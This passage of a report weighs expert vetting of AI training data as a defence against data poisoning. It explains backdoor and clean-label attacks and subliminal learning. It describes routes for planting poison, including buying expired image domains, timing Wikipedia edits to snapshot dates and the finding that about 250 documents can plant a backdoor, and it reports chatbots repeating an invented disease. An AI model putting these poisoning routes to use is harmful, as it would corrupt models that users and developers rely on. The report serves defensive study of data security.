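# Expert-vetted training data as a defence against data poisoning: how reliable vetting is and what it costs in dataset size

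## What data poisoning is and what vetting a training set involves

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering examples in an AI model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A poisoned example can be a document, an image with its label, or a prompt with its answer. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. Language models have widened the problem because their developers take most of the training text from the public web. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that "almost anyone can create this content".

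One proposed defence is to train only on vetted data, meaning data that experts have reviewed item by item or that comes only from sources with their own review. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends using authoritative sources wherever possible. It advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data to avoid it until some trust infrastructure exists. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 94 studies, also stresses the need for curated and auditable training text. Vetting leaves less data to train on, and how much this matters depends on how much data a model needs.

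### How a language model learns, and from what

A language model processes text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts the next token of a document, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. Fine-tuning comes later, uses far less data, and shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by training it on prompts paired with good answers.

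The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, has published all the training data for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a good example of the stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model can handle. Fine-tuning had three steps. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and finally practised on problems and received a reward for good solutions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the long-text stage at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total.

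Web pages make up 76.1% of the pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. English Wikipedia, probably the first source most people would name as reviewed, supplies 0.04%, according to *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that trained other models on the same corpus. Midtraining uses different material, more than half of it written by other language models. One portion, 5.6 billion tokens of mathematics, consists of web pages that Alibaba's Qwen3 model rewrote. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the list of data for the first two steps of fine-tuning, which comprises 2.1 million examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 302,000 of the examples come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project.

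Commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It gives the total as trillions of tokens but doesn't name any dataset. Anthropic's first filing under the same law was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The European Union also requires public summaries, and CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* describes a template with much the same source types. An outsider cannot tell from such broad disclosures how much of a commercial model's data anyone reviewed.

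### Who could tamper with the data

Web authors have the easiest access to training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with no special privileges, who posts comments on other people's pages without knowing which pages a developer will collect. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a similar effort already under way, called Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to link to pages of corrupted text for AI crawlers to pick up. The project is evidence that some people are willing to poison training data, but not that they have succeeded.

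Contributors to a respected source, such as Wikipedia editors or programmers who share code, can damage it deliberately or by accident. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports that paid translators who used AI introduced errors into articles, and that editors then restricted some of the translators. Such accidents are not poisoning, but a saboteur could use the same editing rights to insert errors on purpose.

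Contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility of adversaries infiltrating those contractors. Insiders at the developer can also change data after it arrives, which is why the NSA guidance recommends protecting it from ingestion onward.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining, which anyone on the web can reach, from later stages, which require access that outsiders lack. The distinction seems right for most attacks, but it is less clear for Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning data includes WildChat prompts typed by members of the public. An outsider could in principle have placed text in that data without any special access.

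### The kinds of poisoning that matter for vetting

NIST classifies poisoning attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, and developers usually notice because its scores on ordinary tests fall. Targeted and backdoor poisoning change behaviour on a small set of inputs. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them. This is a major reason to inspect the training data as well as the finished model.

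| Kind | Harmless example | What a careful reader of one example sees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A photograph of a cat with the label "dog" | An error |
| False fact | A well-written page that places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon | An error, if the reader knows the subject or looks it up |
| Backdoor | Cookery questions with the word "marigold", each with an answer in rhyme | An oddity, perhaps noticeable only across several examples |
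| Clean-label poisoning | A photograph of a cat with the label "cat" and a pattern too faint to see | Nothing wrong |
| Hidden trait | Lists of numbers from a model that is fond of owls | Nothing wrong |

These kinds overlap. "Backdoor" describes what happens to the model and "clean-label" describes how the example looks, so an attacker can build a backdoor out of clean-label examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) represents a clean example as (x, y), where x is the input and y its label or answer. The attacker replaces it with (T(x), L(y)), where the function T inserts the trigger and L changes the label. If only the label changes, the result is a plain wrong label. If T changes the input and the label is still correct for it, the result is clean-label poisoning. The usual measure of an attack is the attack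 success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, those test inputs contain the trigger.

Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Fendley and colleagues found that some papers use "stealthiness" to mean resistance to detection, while others use it to mean a small share of poisoned data. Some researchers also extend "poisoning" to attacks in which the attacker changes the training procedure itself and hands over a finished model, which no review of training data could catch. NIST defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the examples but not the labels, whereas Fendley and colleagues ask whether a human labeller would judge each label correct. The second definition matters more for vetting because it implies that a reviewer who checks only whether labels are right will pass every clean-label example.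 Text is open to the same problem. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites backdoors that attackers planted with harmless-looking questions and answers.

The newest kind of poisoning transmits hidden traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same method also transmitted broader misbehaviour. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports transmission even after the researchers had filtered the data for references to the trait. Ordinary prose can also transmit traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points after they were trained on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text. It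 rose by 18 points when the paraphrased text contradicted the preference.

Expert vetting looks hopeless against subliminal learning, because the text contains nothing for a reader to find. It is much less certain how widely the effect occurs. The original experiments used simple traits, and the Nature Asia summary of them describes the mechanism as unclear. The evidence mostly concerns a teacher and student that are copies of the same model, and results across different models are mixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested open models using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model, and it usually needed the same background instructions in training and testing. In one set-up, the word "wolf" appeared in 50.4% of answers when the instructions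 matched, 12.9% when the test had none, and 8.9% before training. These findings may not apply to the OpenAI models that gave Cloud and colleagues their most reliable results, because OpenAI does not publish the details of the fine-tuning service they used.

Hidden traits count as poisoning only when somebody exploits them on purpose. They still matter when choosing sources, because other models now write so much midtraining text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests checking the source rather than the text, by recording where the data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

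### Four practices that share the name "curation"

A curator is the person or body that decides what enters a dataset, but at least four practices are called curation, and each fails in a different way. The NSA guidance describes LAION-2B and COYO-700M as "curated", though both are enormous lists of image links that no expert reviewed item by item. It describes Wikipedia, where editors do check one another's work, only as "collected". In Graf and colleagues, "data curation" means using software to remove duplicates and poor pages.

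Choosing reputable sources leaves the checking to others, such as a journal's referees, an encyclopaedia's editors or a publisher. It fails when they miss poisoned material, or when the source is reputable for reasons other than resistance to sabotage. For web-crawled data, the NSA calls one-off judgements about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and prefers agreement across many sites.

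In expert review, a qualified person reads every example before it enters the training set. This is well suited to catching factual errors and wrong labels. Reviewers can miss bad examples when they are tired, when they lack the relevant knowledge, or when an example contains nothing a reader would object to. The NSA makes this last point about subtle edits that look valid to people but affect what a machine learns.

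Automated filters can check an entire training set, including text that no person will read. Some look for attacks, usually on the assumption that poisoned examples differ measurably from clean ones. NIST describes an early method that drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added, but this does little against a backdoor that doesn't affect accuracy. Most software that sorts web text isn't designed to stop attackers. Developers use quality filters, for example, to improve models by dropping documents that score poorly. A well-written poisoned page can score highly, and may then be repeated in the training set. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate their method for selecting web text with a curve that discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times.

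The fourth practice is to use access rules to restrict who can edit the data, and to track any changes. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, reveals any later change, and a digital signature ties each revision to a person. None of these measures checks the content itself, so a file that already contained a poisoned example when the curator computed its hash will still match that hash, and an insider with permission to edit can sign a harmful revision.

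### Counting what gets through

For poison that arrives from outside, a single multiplication connects these practices:

surviving poisoned examples = attempts × share admitted by the source × share missed by review

An attempt is a poisoned example that an attacker submits or posts. The attacker decides how many attempts to make, and the number can be very large where posting is free and automatic.

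The share admitted by the source is the fraction of poisoning attempts still present when the developer copies it. An open comment page may admit nearly everything, while an encyclopaedia whose editors revert vandalism within minutes admits less. Developers try to reduce this share by choosing their sources well.

The share missed by review, or miss rate, is the fraction of poisoned examples that reviewers or filters pass as clean. The false alarm rate is the fraction of clean examples that they wrongly flag. False alarms do not appear in the multiplication, but they shrink the dataset and take up reviewers' time.

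Graf and colleagues use a formula of the same form for web comments, multiplying the chances that a page accepts the comment, a crawler captures it and the filters let it pass. If p is the product, an attacker needs about n/p attempts to place n examples. Halving either of the probabilities the defender controls doubles the number of attempts needed, which is a serious obstacle if each attempt uses up money or a reputation but a slight one if a script makes the attempts.

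Multiplying the share of poisoned examples that a source admits by the share that a reviewer misses works only if the reviewer's miss rate is measured on examples the source has already admitted. Editors remove the clumsy attempts first, so those that reach the reviewer are harder to spot than average, and a miss rate measured on clumsy test cases will make the defence look better than it is. The same applies when a filter screens examples before a human reads them. The calculation also leaves out tampering after review, because an insider who edits the finished dataset bypasses both checks.

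UK AISI and its partners found that as few as 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of four different sizes, which is a reason to care more about the number of poisoned documents than about their percentage of the training set.

Whether expert vetting is worth adopting then depends on how small it can make the last two factors against an attacker who knows that somebody will be checking, and on what a developer loses by excluding everything unvetted. Vetted data can also be used without excluding the rest. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists defences that use a small clean set to detect or repair a poisoned model after training. A vetted set that helps a developer check, weight or repair training on a larger unvetted set is called a trusted reference set. The strict version of the defence gives up the larger set entirely. By the token counts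 in *SwaFlow*, a rule that admitted only English Wikipedia would have kept 2.7 billion of the roughly 6.4 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining corpus.

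## How well reputable sources keep false and planted text out

Choosing reputable sources is the easiest form of vetting, but its value depends on how much false text those sources let through. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this for medicine in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They sorted the 22 parts of The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, into "stable" and "vulnerable" ones, and simulated an attack on models trained on the collection.

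### Which sources count as stable

In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the researchers call a part vulnerable if nobody moderates it through peer review, expert verification, government vetting or a similarly rigorous process. They judged each part as if someone were compiling it again today, because a fixed old copy can no longer change. They classed fifteen parts as stable and seven as vulnerable. The table groups their reasons.

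| Main reason | Parts of The Pile | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A public body or expert panel reviews the content | PubMed Abstracts, PubMed Central, NIH ExPorter | Stable |
| Moderators or members keep order | arXiv, PhilPapers, Wikipedia, Books3, BookCorpus2, Ubuntu IRC | Stable |
| Official or legal records | EuroParl, FreeLaw, USPTO Backgrounds | Stable |
| Old text, or text from one closed group | Gutenberg, Enron Emails, DM Mathematics | Stable |
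| Almost anyone can contribute | Common Crawl, OpenWebText, GitHub, Stack Exchange, HackerNews, OpenSubtitles, YouTube Subtitles | Vulnerable |

The sources classed as stable are protected in very different ways. Nobody can tamper with the Gutenberg books, which all date from before 1919, though their medical content may be badly out of date. Moderators at arXiv, a site for scientific papers, screen for offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism, but this falls far short of checking results. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Books3 counts as stable although it came from an invitation-only file-sharing site that relied on user votes, while OpenWebText, which relies on votes by Reddit users, counts as vulnerable. Closed membership may explain the difference, but user votes don't establish that a text is true. "Stable" is best read as meaning that an outsider would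 find it hard to plant text in the source, not that the source is accurate.

Most of The Pile's mentions of the medical concepts that the researchers tracked come from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's collection of biomedical papers, but a significant share come from Common Crawl, a huge copy of the open web. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of medical concepts from unmoderated web sources at about 27.4%. This figure measures how much of the medical text an attacker could hope to reach, not how much is contaminated, and it depends on the researchers' judgement of which sources are well moderated.

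### What the simulated attack found

Alber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to write 50,000 articles of medical misinformation, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They then trained one clean and six poisoned models, each with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 31.4 billion tokens. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with as little as 0.001% of the text poisoned. To measure harm, they read hundreds of passages from the clean and poisoned models.

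Even at the lowest proportion, 0.001% of the training text, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to Artsi and colleagues. In a summary for doctors, Carew gives the P value as 0.038, which means that a difference this large would turn up by chance about four times in a hundred if the poison did nothing. The evidence at this proportion is therefore fairly thin. For the same proportion, the technology site TechSpot reports a different measure, that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. For the larger model, 0.001% of the training text is about a million tokens, or some 1,700 of the false articles.

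The poisoned models matched clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about research abstracts. One likely reason is that these benchmarks cover all of medicine, while the attack targeted a limited set of topics. The models were also small by current standards, and even the clean ones may have answered too few questions correctly for poisoning to lower the scores much.

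The supplement describes three repairs the researchers tried: adding an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplying the model with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful answers. This result may not apply to commercial chatbots, because the tested models had no prior training in following instructions or using supplied documents.

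A fourth measure did better, catching 91.9% of harmful passages. It used software to compare the models' medical statements with a database of known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. Other software had compiled that database from PubMed papers, so this check also depends on the peer-reviewed literature being mostly sound.

The experiment measured the effect of false text already in the training data. The researchers mixed their articles directly into the training batches, without trying to get any of them past a web filter, a Wikipedia editor or a journal. Estimating how much false text gets into reputable sources requires studies of those sources.

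### What peer reviewers miss

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before a journal accepts it, is the main reason to trust PubMed. Several research teams have tested reviewers by planting errors. In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the BMJ, a general medical journal, took a paper the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded found a median of two errors. None found more than five, and 16% found none.

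For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial with 607 of the journal's reviewers, putting nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers found on average between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that in another study, 68% of reviewers of an invented manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions.

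The two BMJ experiments imply that reviewers missed roughly 67% to 75% of planted errors, but that rate makes the reviewers look worse than they were. One participant later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered to look for more on request. A single fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, so a manuscript with nine is much more likely to be rejected than an average of three errors found suggests.

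An attacker, however, would have no reason to plant nine errors. For one false claim in an otherwise sound paper, the miss rate per error is more relevant. If each reviewer overlooks 70% of such claims, and reviewers err independently, two reviewers will both miss the claim 49% of the time and three will all miss it 34% of the time. Real reviewers probably tend to overlook the same subtle errors, which would let more false claims through.

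These numbers are a rough guide at best, since both BMJ experiments are old and come from one journal. They may also overstate how well peer review defends against deliberate deception, because the planted errors were visible in the text, while a competent forger can invent data and write a paper with no visible errors.

### Fabricated papers on an industrial scale

Businesses known as paper mills exploit this weakness by mass-producing poor or fabricated manuscripts and selling places in the author list to researchers who need publications. This is not data poisoning, because the customers want to advance their careers rather than corrupt AI models, but it gives some idea of how much fabricated text an organised group can get into journals.

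Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) assembled a list of 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*. They found that the number of such articles was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for scientific publications as a whole. Retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, were doubling every 3.3 years. The researchers acknowledge that part of the growth in suspected fraud may come from people looking harder for it. They also report a consensus among experts that most paper-mill articles remain undetected.

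*A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites estimates that 2% to 46% of the manuscripts journals received between 2019 and 2021 came from paper mills. The share among published papers should be lower, but the range is too wide to give a useful estimate of how much of what journals publish is contaminated.

Contamination also varies greatly between subjects. Richardson and colleagues compared neighbouring fields in RNA biology. Journals had retracted about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, but the rate peaked at about 4% for papers on microRNAs and cancer. An average for "peer-reviewed biology" would hide this difference, which matters because a model's answers on a narrow topic may depend heavily on the papers in that field.

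Retraction removes only some of the false text that journals publish. The same team examined 2,213 articles that critics had linked to one another through duplicated images. Such duplication implies that the studies did not take place as described, but journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles. A developer who screened out every retracted paper would still have included the other two-thirds in the training data.

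Even text that looks wrong can get published. Richardson and colleagues flagged 183 engineering conferences for publishing unusually many papers with "tortured phrases", which are odd rewordings of standard terms. Backdoor triggers or answers may also look strange to a careful reader, but a badly run venue may not have one checking its papers.

### An invented disease

False text posted on scientific sites can also easily end up in AI answers. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review). To make the hoax easy to spot, the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the papers and stated in at least one that the whole paper was made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists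 Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "relatively rare", and Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light.

The chatbots probably found the material through live web search, because a few weeks is very little time for new text to pass through training into a released model. The hoax is therefore better evidence about which sources AI systems accept than about poisoned training. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May 2024, so the April answers must have drawn on the other material. Preprints.org withdrew the preprint 23 months later, in April 2026, and any developer who collected papers from the server before then could have picked it up.

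Peer review then failed to stop the hoax from spreading. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper for the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, which later retracted it. By its own figures, Cureus had published 54.8% of the 197,922 manuscripts it received up to April 2026 and retracted 227 articles, or about 0.2% of those published. This low rate could mean that few bad papers are published or that few of them are detected.

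A 2025 case was resolved more quickly. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn papers, drew attention to a report in the journal Medicine about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics suspected that the report copied its images from a 2015 satirical paper on a condition of the same name. A week later the journal retracted the report and five others by overlapping groups of authors. None of the six had been cited. The speed is encouraging, but it resulted from outside scrutiny of a strange and funny paper. A false claim about drug doses in an ordinary-looking paper would be less likely to attract that scrutiny.

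### Wikipedia and slow corrections

Wikipedia has no formal review before publication, so its editors can remove false text only after it appears. Alber and colleagues class the site as stable because of its "reputation for significant moderation", though they acknowledge in the supplement that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. They do not back this classification with figures for how many false passages survive or for how long, which a developer would need.

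Simple arithmetic shows why. If saboteurs add false passages at a steady rate, the number present in a copy made on a random day is about

false passages in the copy = passages added per day × average lifetime in days

Suppose saboteurs add 100 false passages a day to an encyclopaedia, and editors remove 99 of them within an hour but overlook the last one for a year. False passages then last 3.7 days on average, so a copy of the encyclopaedia will contain about 370 of them, including about 365 that editors overlooked. Editors can therefore correct 99% of sabotage almost at once and still leave many errors in the copy, which makes the typical correction time a poor measure of safety.

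The false text that survives would also be concentrated in little-read articles, on subjects where the training data may include few other texts that contradict it. The formula underestimates how much planted text gets through if attackers know when the copying will happen, because they can time their edits to the snapshot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) treats this as a realistic threat.

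The same reasoning applies to journals and preprint servers, where false text can last much longer, as the bixonimania preprint did.

### What moderation still achieves

Defenders of curation can accept all this and still prefer moderated sources, arguing that moderation makes each attempt harder and limits how many succeed, even if it misses some items. Several of the figures support this argument.

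The best evidence that journals keep out more false text than the open web does comes from comparing volumes. Alber and colleagues produced 50,000 false articles for under $100, and posting text on the open web costs very little. Richardson and colleagues' list of suspected paper-mill articles, which covers years of commercial fraud, has only 32,786 entries, equal to less than 0.6% of the 5.6 million articles published in 2020 alone. The true total is surely larger, perhaps many times larger, but fraudsters with a strong financial motive have still placed far less false text in journals than a script could post on comment pages.

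Editors reject most of the fake manuscripts that paper mills submit, according to the *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors*. *How to fight fake papers* explains that mills set their prices partly by a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite it, so buyers pay more to get into a better journal.

Stricter selection seems to help too. Richardson and colleagues studied ARDA, a business that guaranteed publication in 188 journals over several years. The commercial database Scopus covered 106 of these journals, while the US National Library of Medicine's MEDLINE covered two. Part of this gap exists because MEDLINE is limited to biomedicine. Removing journals from a database is also less effective than it might be, because ARDA replaced those that Scopus had dropped.

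A source's peer-review status can itself help filter out false material. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), researchers planted false datasets for AI research agents to find, and the attack worked on all three systems tested. In some cases an agent discarded the planted data because it had not been peer reviewed, but much of the agents' apparent resistance came from never finding the data. Rejecting whatever has not been peer reviewed is a crude rule, but it would have excluded the bixonimania preprints, which no chatbot should have treated as established medicine.

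The cost argument is weakening as language models improve. Singer's *Confronting the inevitable* (2025) points out that the cost of producing a fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. If submissions multiply and the number of reviewers does not, either papers have to wait longer for review or reviewers have to miss a larger share of the fraud. Singer also expects the same technology to help detect fraud, for example by checking for implausible ties between authors and editors.

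Limiting how much text an attacker can place also helps only if the attack needs a lot of it. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites one mill that placed 450 papers, more than the 250 documents that sufficed for the backdoor in the UK AISI experiments. The comparison is loose because none of those papers had to get a trigger past a reviewer. Still, it suggests that a patient, well-funded attacker could place enough text in weak journals to affect a model, though moderation would stop most casual attackers.

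Fraud leaves patterns, so developers can filter out suspect papers instead of trusting or rejecting journals as a class. At PLOS ONE, a large general science journal, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 suspicious editors, or 0.25% of its editors. They had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, so excluding everything they handled would remove nearly a third of the known bad papers while losing very little data. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers used retractions to identify many of the editors. The method would be less effective against a fraud that nobody had yet begun to uncover.

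## Keeping a vetted dataset unchanged until training

After experts have vetted every item, the developer still has to train on the same items they reviewed. Months can pass between review and training, and in that time the data may sit on other people's websites, a contractor's systems or the developer's own servers. Suppose reviewers approve a million images without missing a poisoned one, and strangers then replace 0.01% of them. The model will train on 100 images that no reviewer saw.

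In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and eight colleagues measured two ways this could happen. Their measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and some dataset maintainers have since changed their practices, so the figures describe past exposure.

### Lists of addresses whose content can change

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. Distributing the images themselves would be expensive or would raise privacy and copyright problems. The published list stays fixed, but whoever owns a site can change what its address returns, and anyone can buy a domain name once its owner stops paying for it. Attacks that exploit the difference between what the maintainer saw and what a later user downloads are called "split-view poisoning".

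In the ten datasets the researchers checked, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. Older datasets were generally more exposed, and PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, had the highest share. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any one of the datasets for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. When the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and left the captions unchanged, the resulting model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

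A list can already be out of date when it is released. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on its release day 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that could have been bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains collected early on to expire.

The team bought a few of the expired domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, then logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team also searched two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. One domain looked suspicious, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. The search would have missed a small or careful attack, because the team skipped domains with few images in one dataset and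 checked only a sample of domains in the other.

### Copies made at predictable times

Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, called "frontrunning poisoning". Its editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies of the site, which Wikipedia publishes in full twice a month on known dates. A false edit therefore only has to last until the article is copied. The copy keeps the edit permanently, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later.

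The researchers used Wikipedia's public edit history, without making any test edits, to work out how predictable the copying was and how long editors took to reverse changes. They found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From this analysis, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The NSA and its partner agencies repeat this estimate.

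The 6.5% figure is the average chance, across all articles, that a single well-timed edit is still in place when the copying happens. It is closer to a success rate per attempt, or the share of poisoned examples that the source admits. Poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopaedia would mean editing every article in it. Planting 250 altered articles, the number of documents that sufficed in the UK AISI experiments, would take about 3,800 edits (250 / 0.065) around a single copying date. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, so an attempt that large would probably attract attention. However, an attacker who chose neglected articles would need fewer edits, and the researchers' timing assumptions were deliberately cautious.

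Smaller Wikipedia editions were often easier targets. Across 35 languages other than English, the estimated rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 had a higher rate than English. Small editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a page will be copied. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, so a successful malicious edit would be diluted by less other text.

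### What hashes protect, and what they throw away

The direct remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image beside its address. A user's download software then computes the hash of each file it receives and discards any that don't match. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing image hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the download tool that sent about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

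Adoption has been uneven, and three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the study, had no such hashes. A hash also protects a dataset only if someone checks it. PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

The bigger problem is that web content often changes for harmless reasons. The researchers had kept the original images from Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset, and compared them with what the same URLs returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Site owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the rest, or replaced them with better versions. A strict hash check would have rejected 62% of the images still available. If nearly all the changes were harmless,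 as is likely, the false alarm rate would also be roughly 62%. Most developers would accept far fewer false alarms from a human reviewer.

A perceptual hash, which gives similar codes to images that look alike, would keep most of these images. COYO-700M includes such hashes. They are adequate for detecting accidental changes but offer little security, because an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose hash matches the original's. The NSA guidance recommends that curators periodically collect the data again and either remove altered items or flag them for review. For Conceptual Captions 3M, the review option would have meant checking 1.8 million images a second time.

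Developers can avoid most of this trouble with a small vetted dataset. A dataset small enough for experts to read is also small enough to store, so the developer can train on the stored copy without going back to the original sites. A few hashes are then enough to detect changes anywhere in the collection, and redesigned web pages don't cause false alarms. Copyright or privacy law may still prevent the curator from sharing the copy.

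Fixed copies go out of date. A journal may retract a paper after the curator has stored it, and a false edit captured in a Wikipedia copy stays there even if Wikipedia later corrects it. The curator therefore needs a way to withdraw items and issue new versions, but each new version gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the data.

### Delay, random order and records of changes

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* proposes two changes to how Wikipedia makes its copies. One is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. An attacker who cannot predict when the copying will reach an article has to hope that it happens before an editor removes the false text. If editors take an average time Δ to catch vandalism and the copying lasts a time T, then roughly

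share of articles protected = 1 − Δ/T

With the measured average of 2.5 hours and a copying period of 24 hours, this comes to about 90%. The estimate assumes that attackers do not keep restoring their edits from new accounts.

The other change is for Wikipedia to make a draft copy, wait, and apply any corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. The researchers estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikipedia would have to ignore everyone else's changes during the wait, or attackers could delete sound text. A developer could get some of the same benefit without Wikipedia's help by comparing one copy with the next and dropping passages that editors removed in between.

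Neither change helps against an edit that editors overlook for months. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out. The NSA guidance of May 2025 still described the copies as being made at known times, but it based this description on the 2023 study.

Signatures and logs help guard against changes made by people who have access to the data. The agencies recommend that a curator sign the original dataset, that everyone who later revises it sign their own revision, and that all changes be recorded in an append-only ledger so that no single person can alter the data undetected. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies concede that developers sometimes need to delete old material, which is awkward with an append-only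 ledger.

Carlini's team suggests a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on the public logs of website security certificates. Outsiders could use it to check that everyone received the same dataset, which they cannot do with a log kept inside one organisation. A maintainer whose systems had been compromised could not quietly send a different list to one chosen user.

Logs are probably most valuable after someone finds a first poisoned example. They let the developer trace who added it and re-examine everything else that person handled, much as the records of suspicious editors at PLOS ONE led to other bad papers. They do much less to stop a trusted contributor's first harmful change.

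### Contractors who are not the experts they claim to be

Hashes and signatures only help if the review was genuine. Developers buy much of their expert-written data from outside companies, and recent reporting raises doubts about how carefully some of them check their workers.

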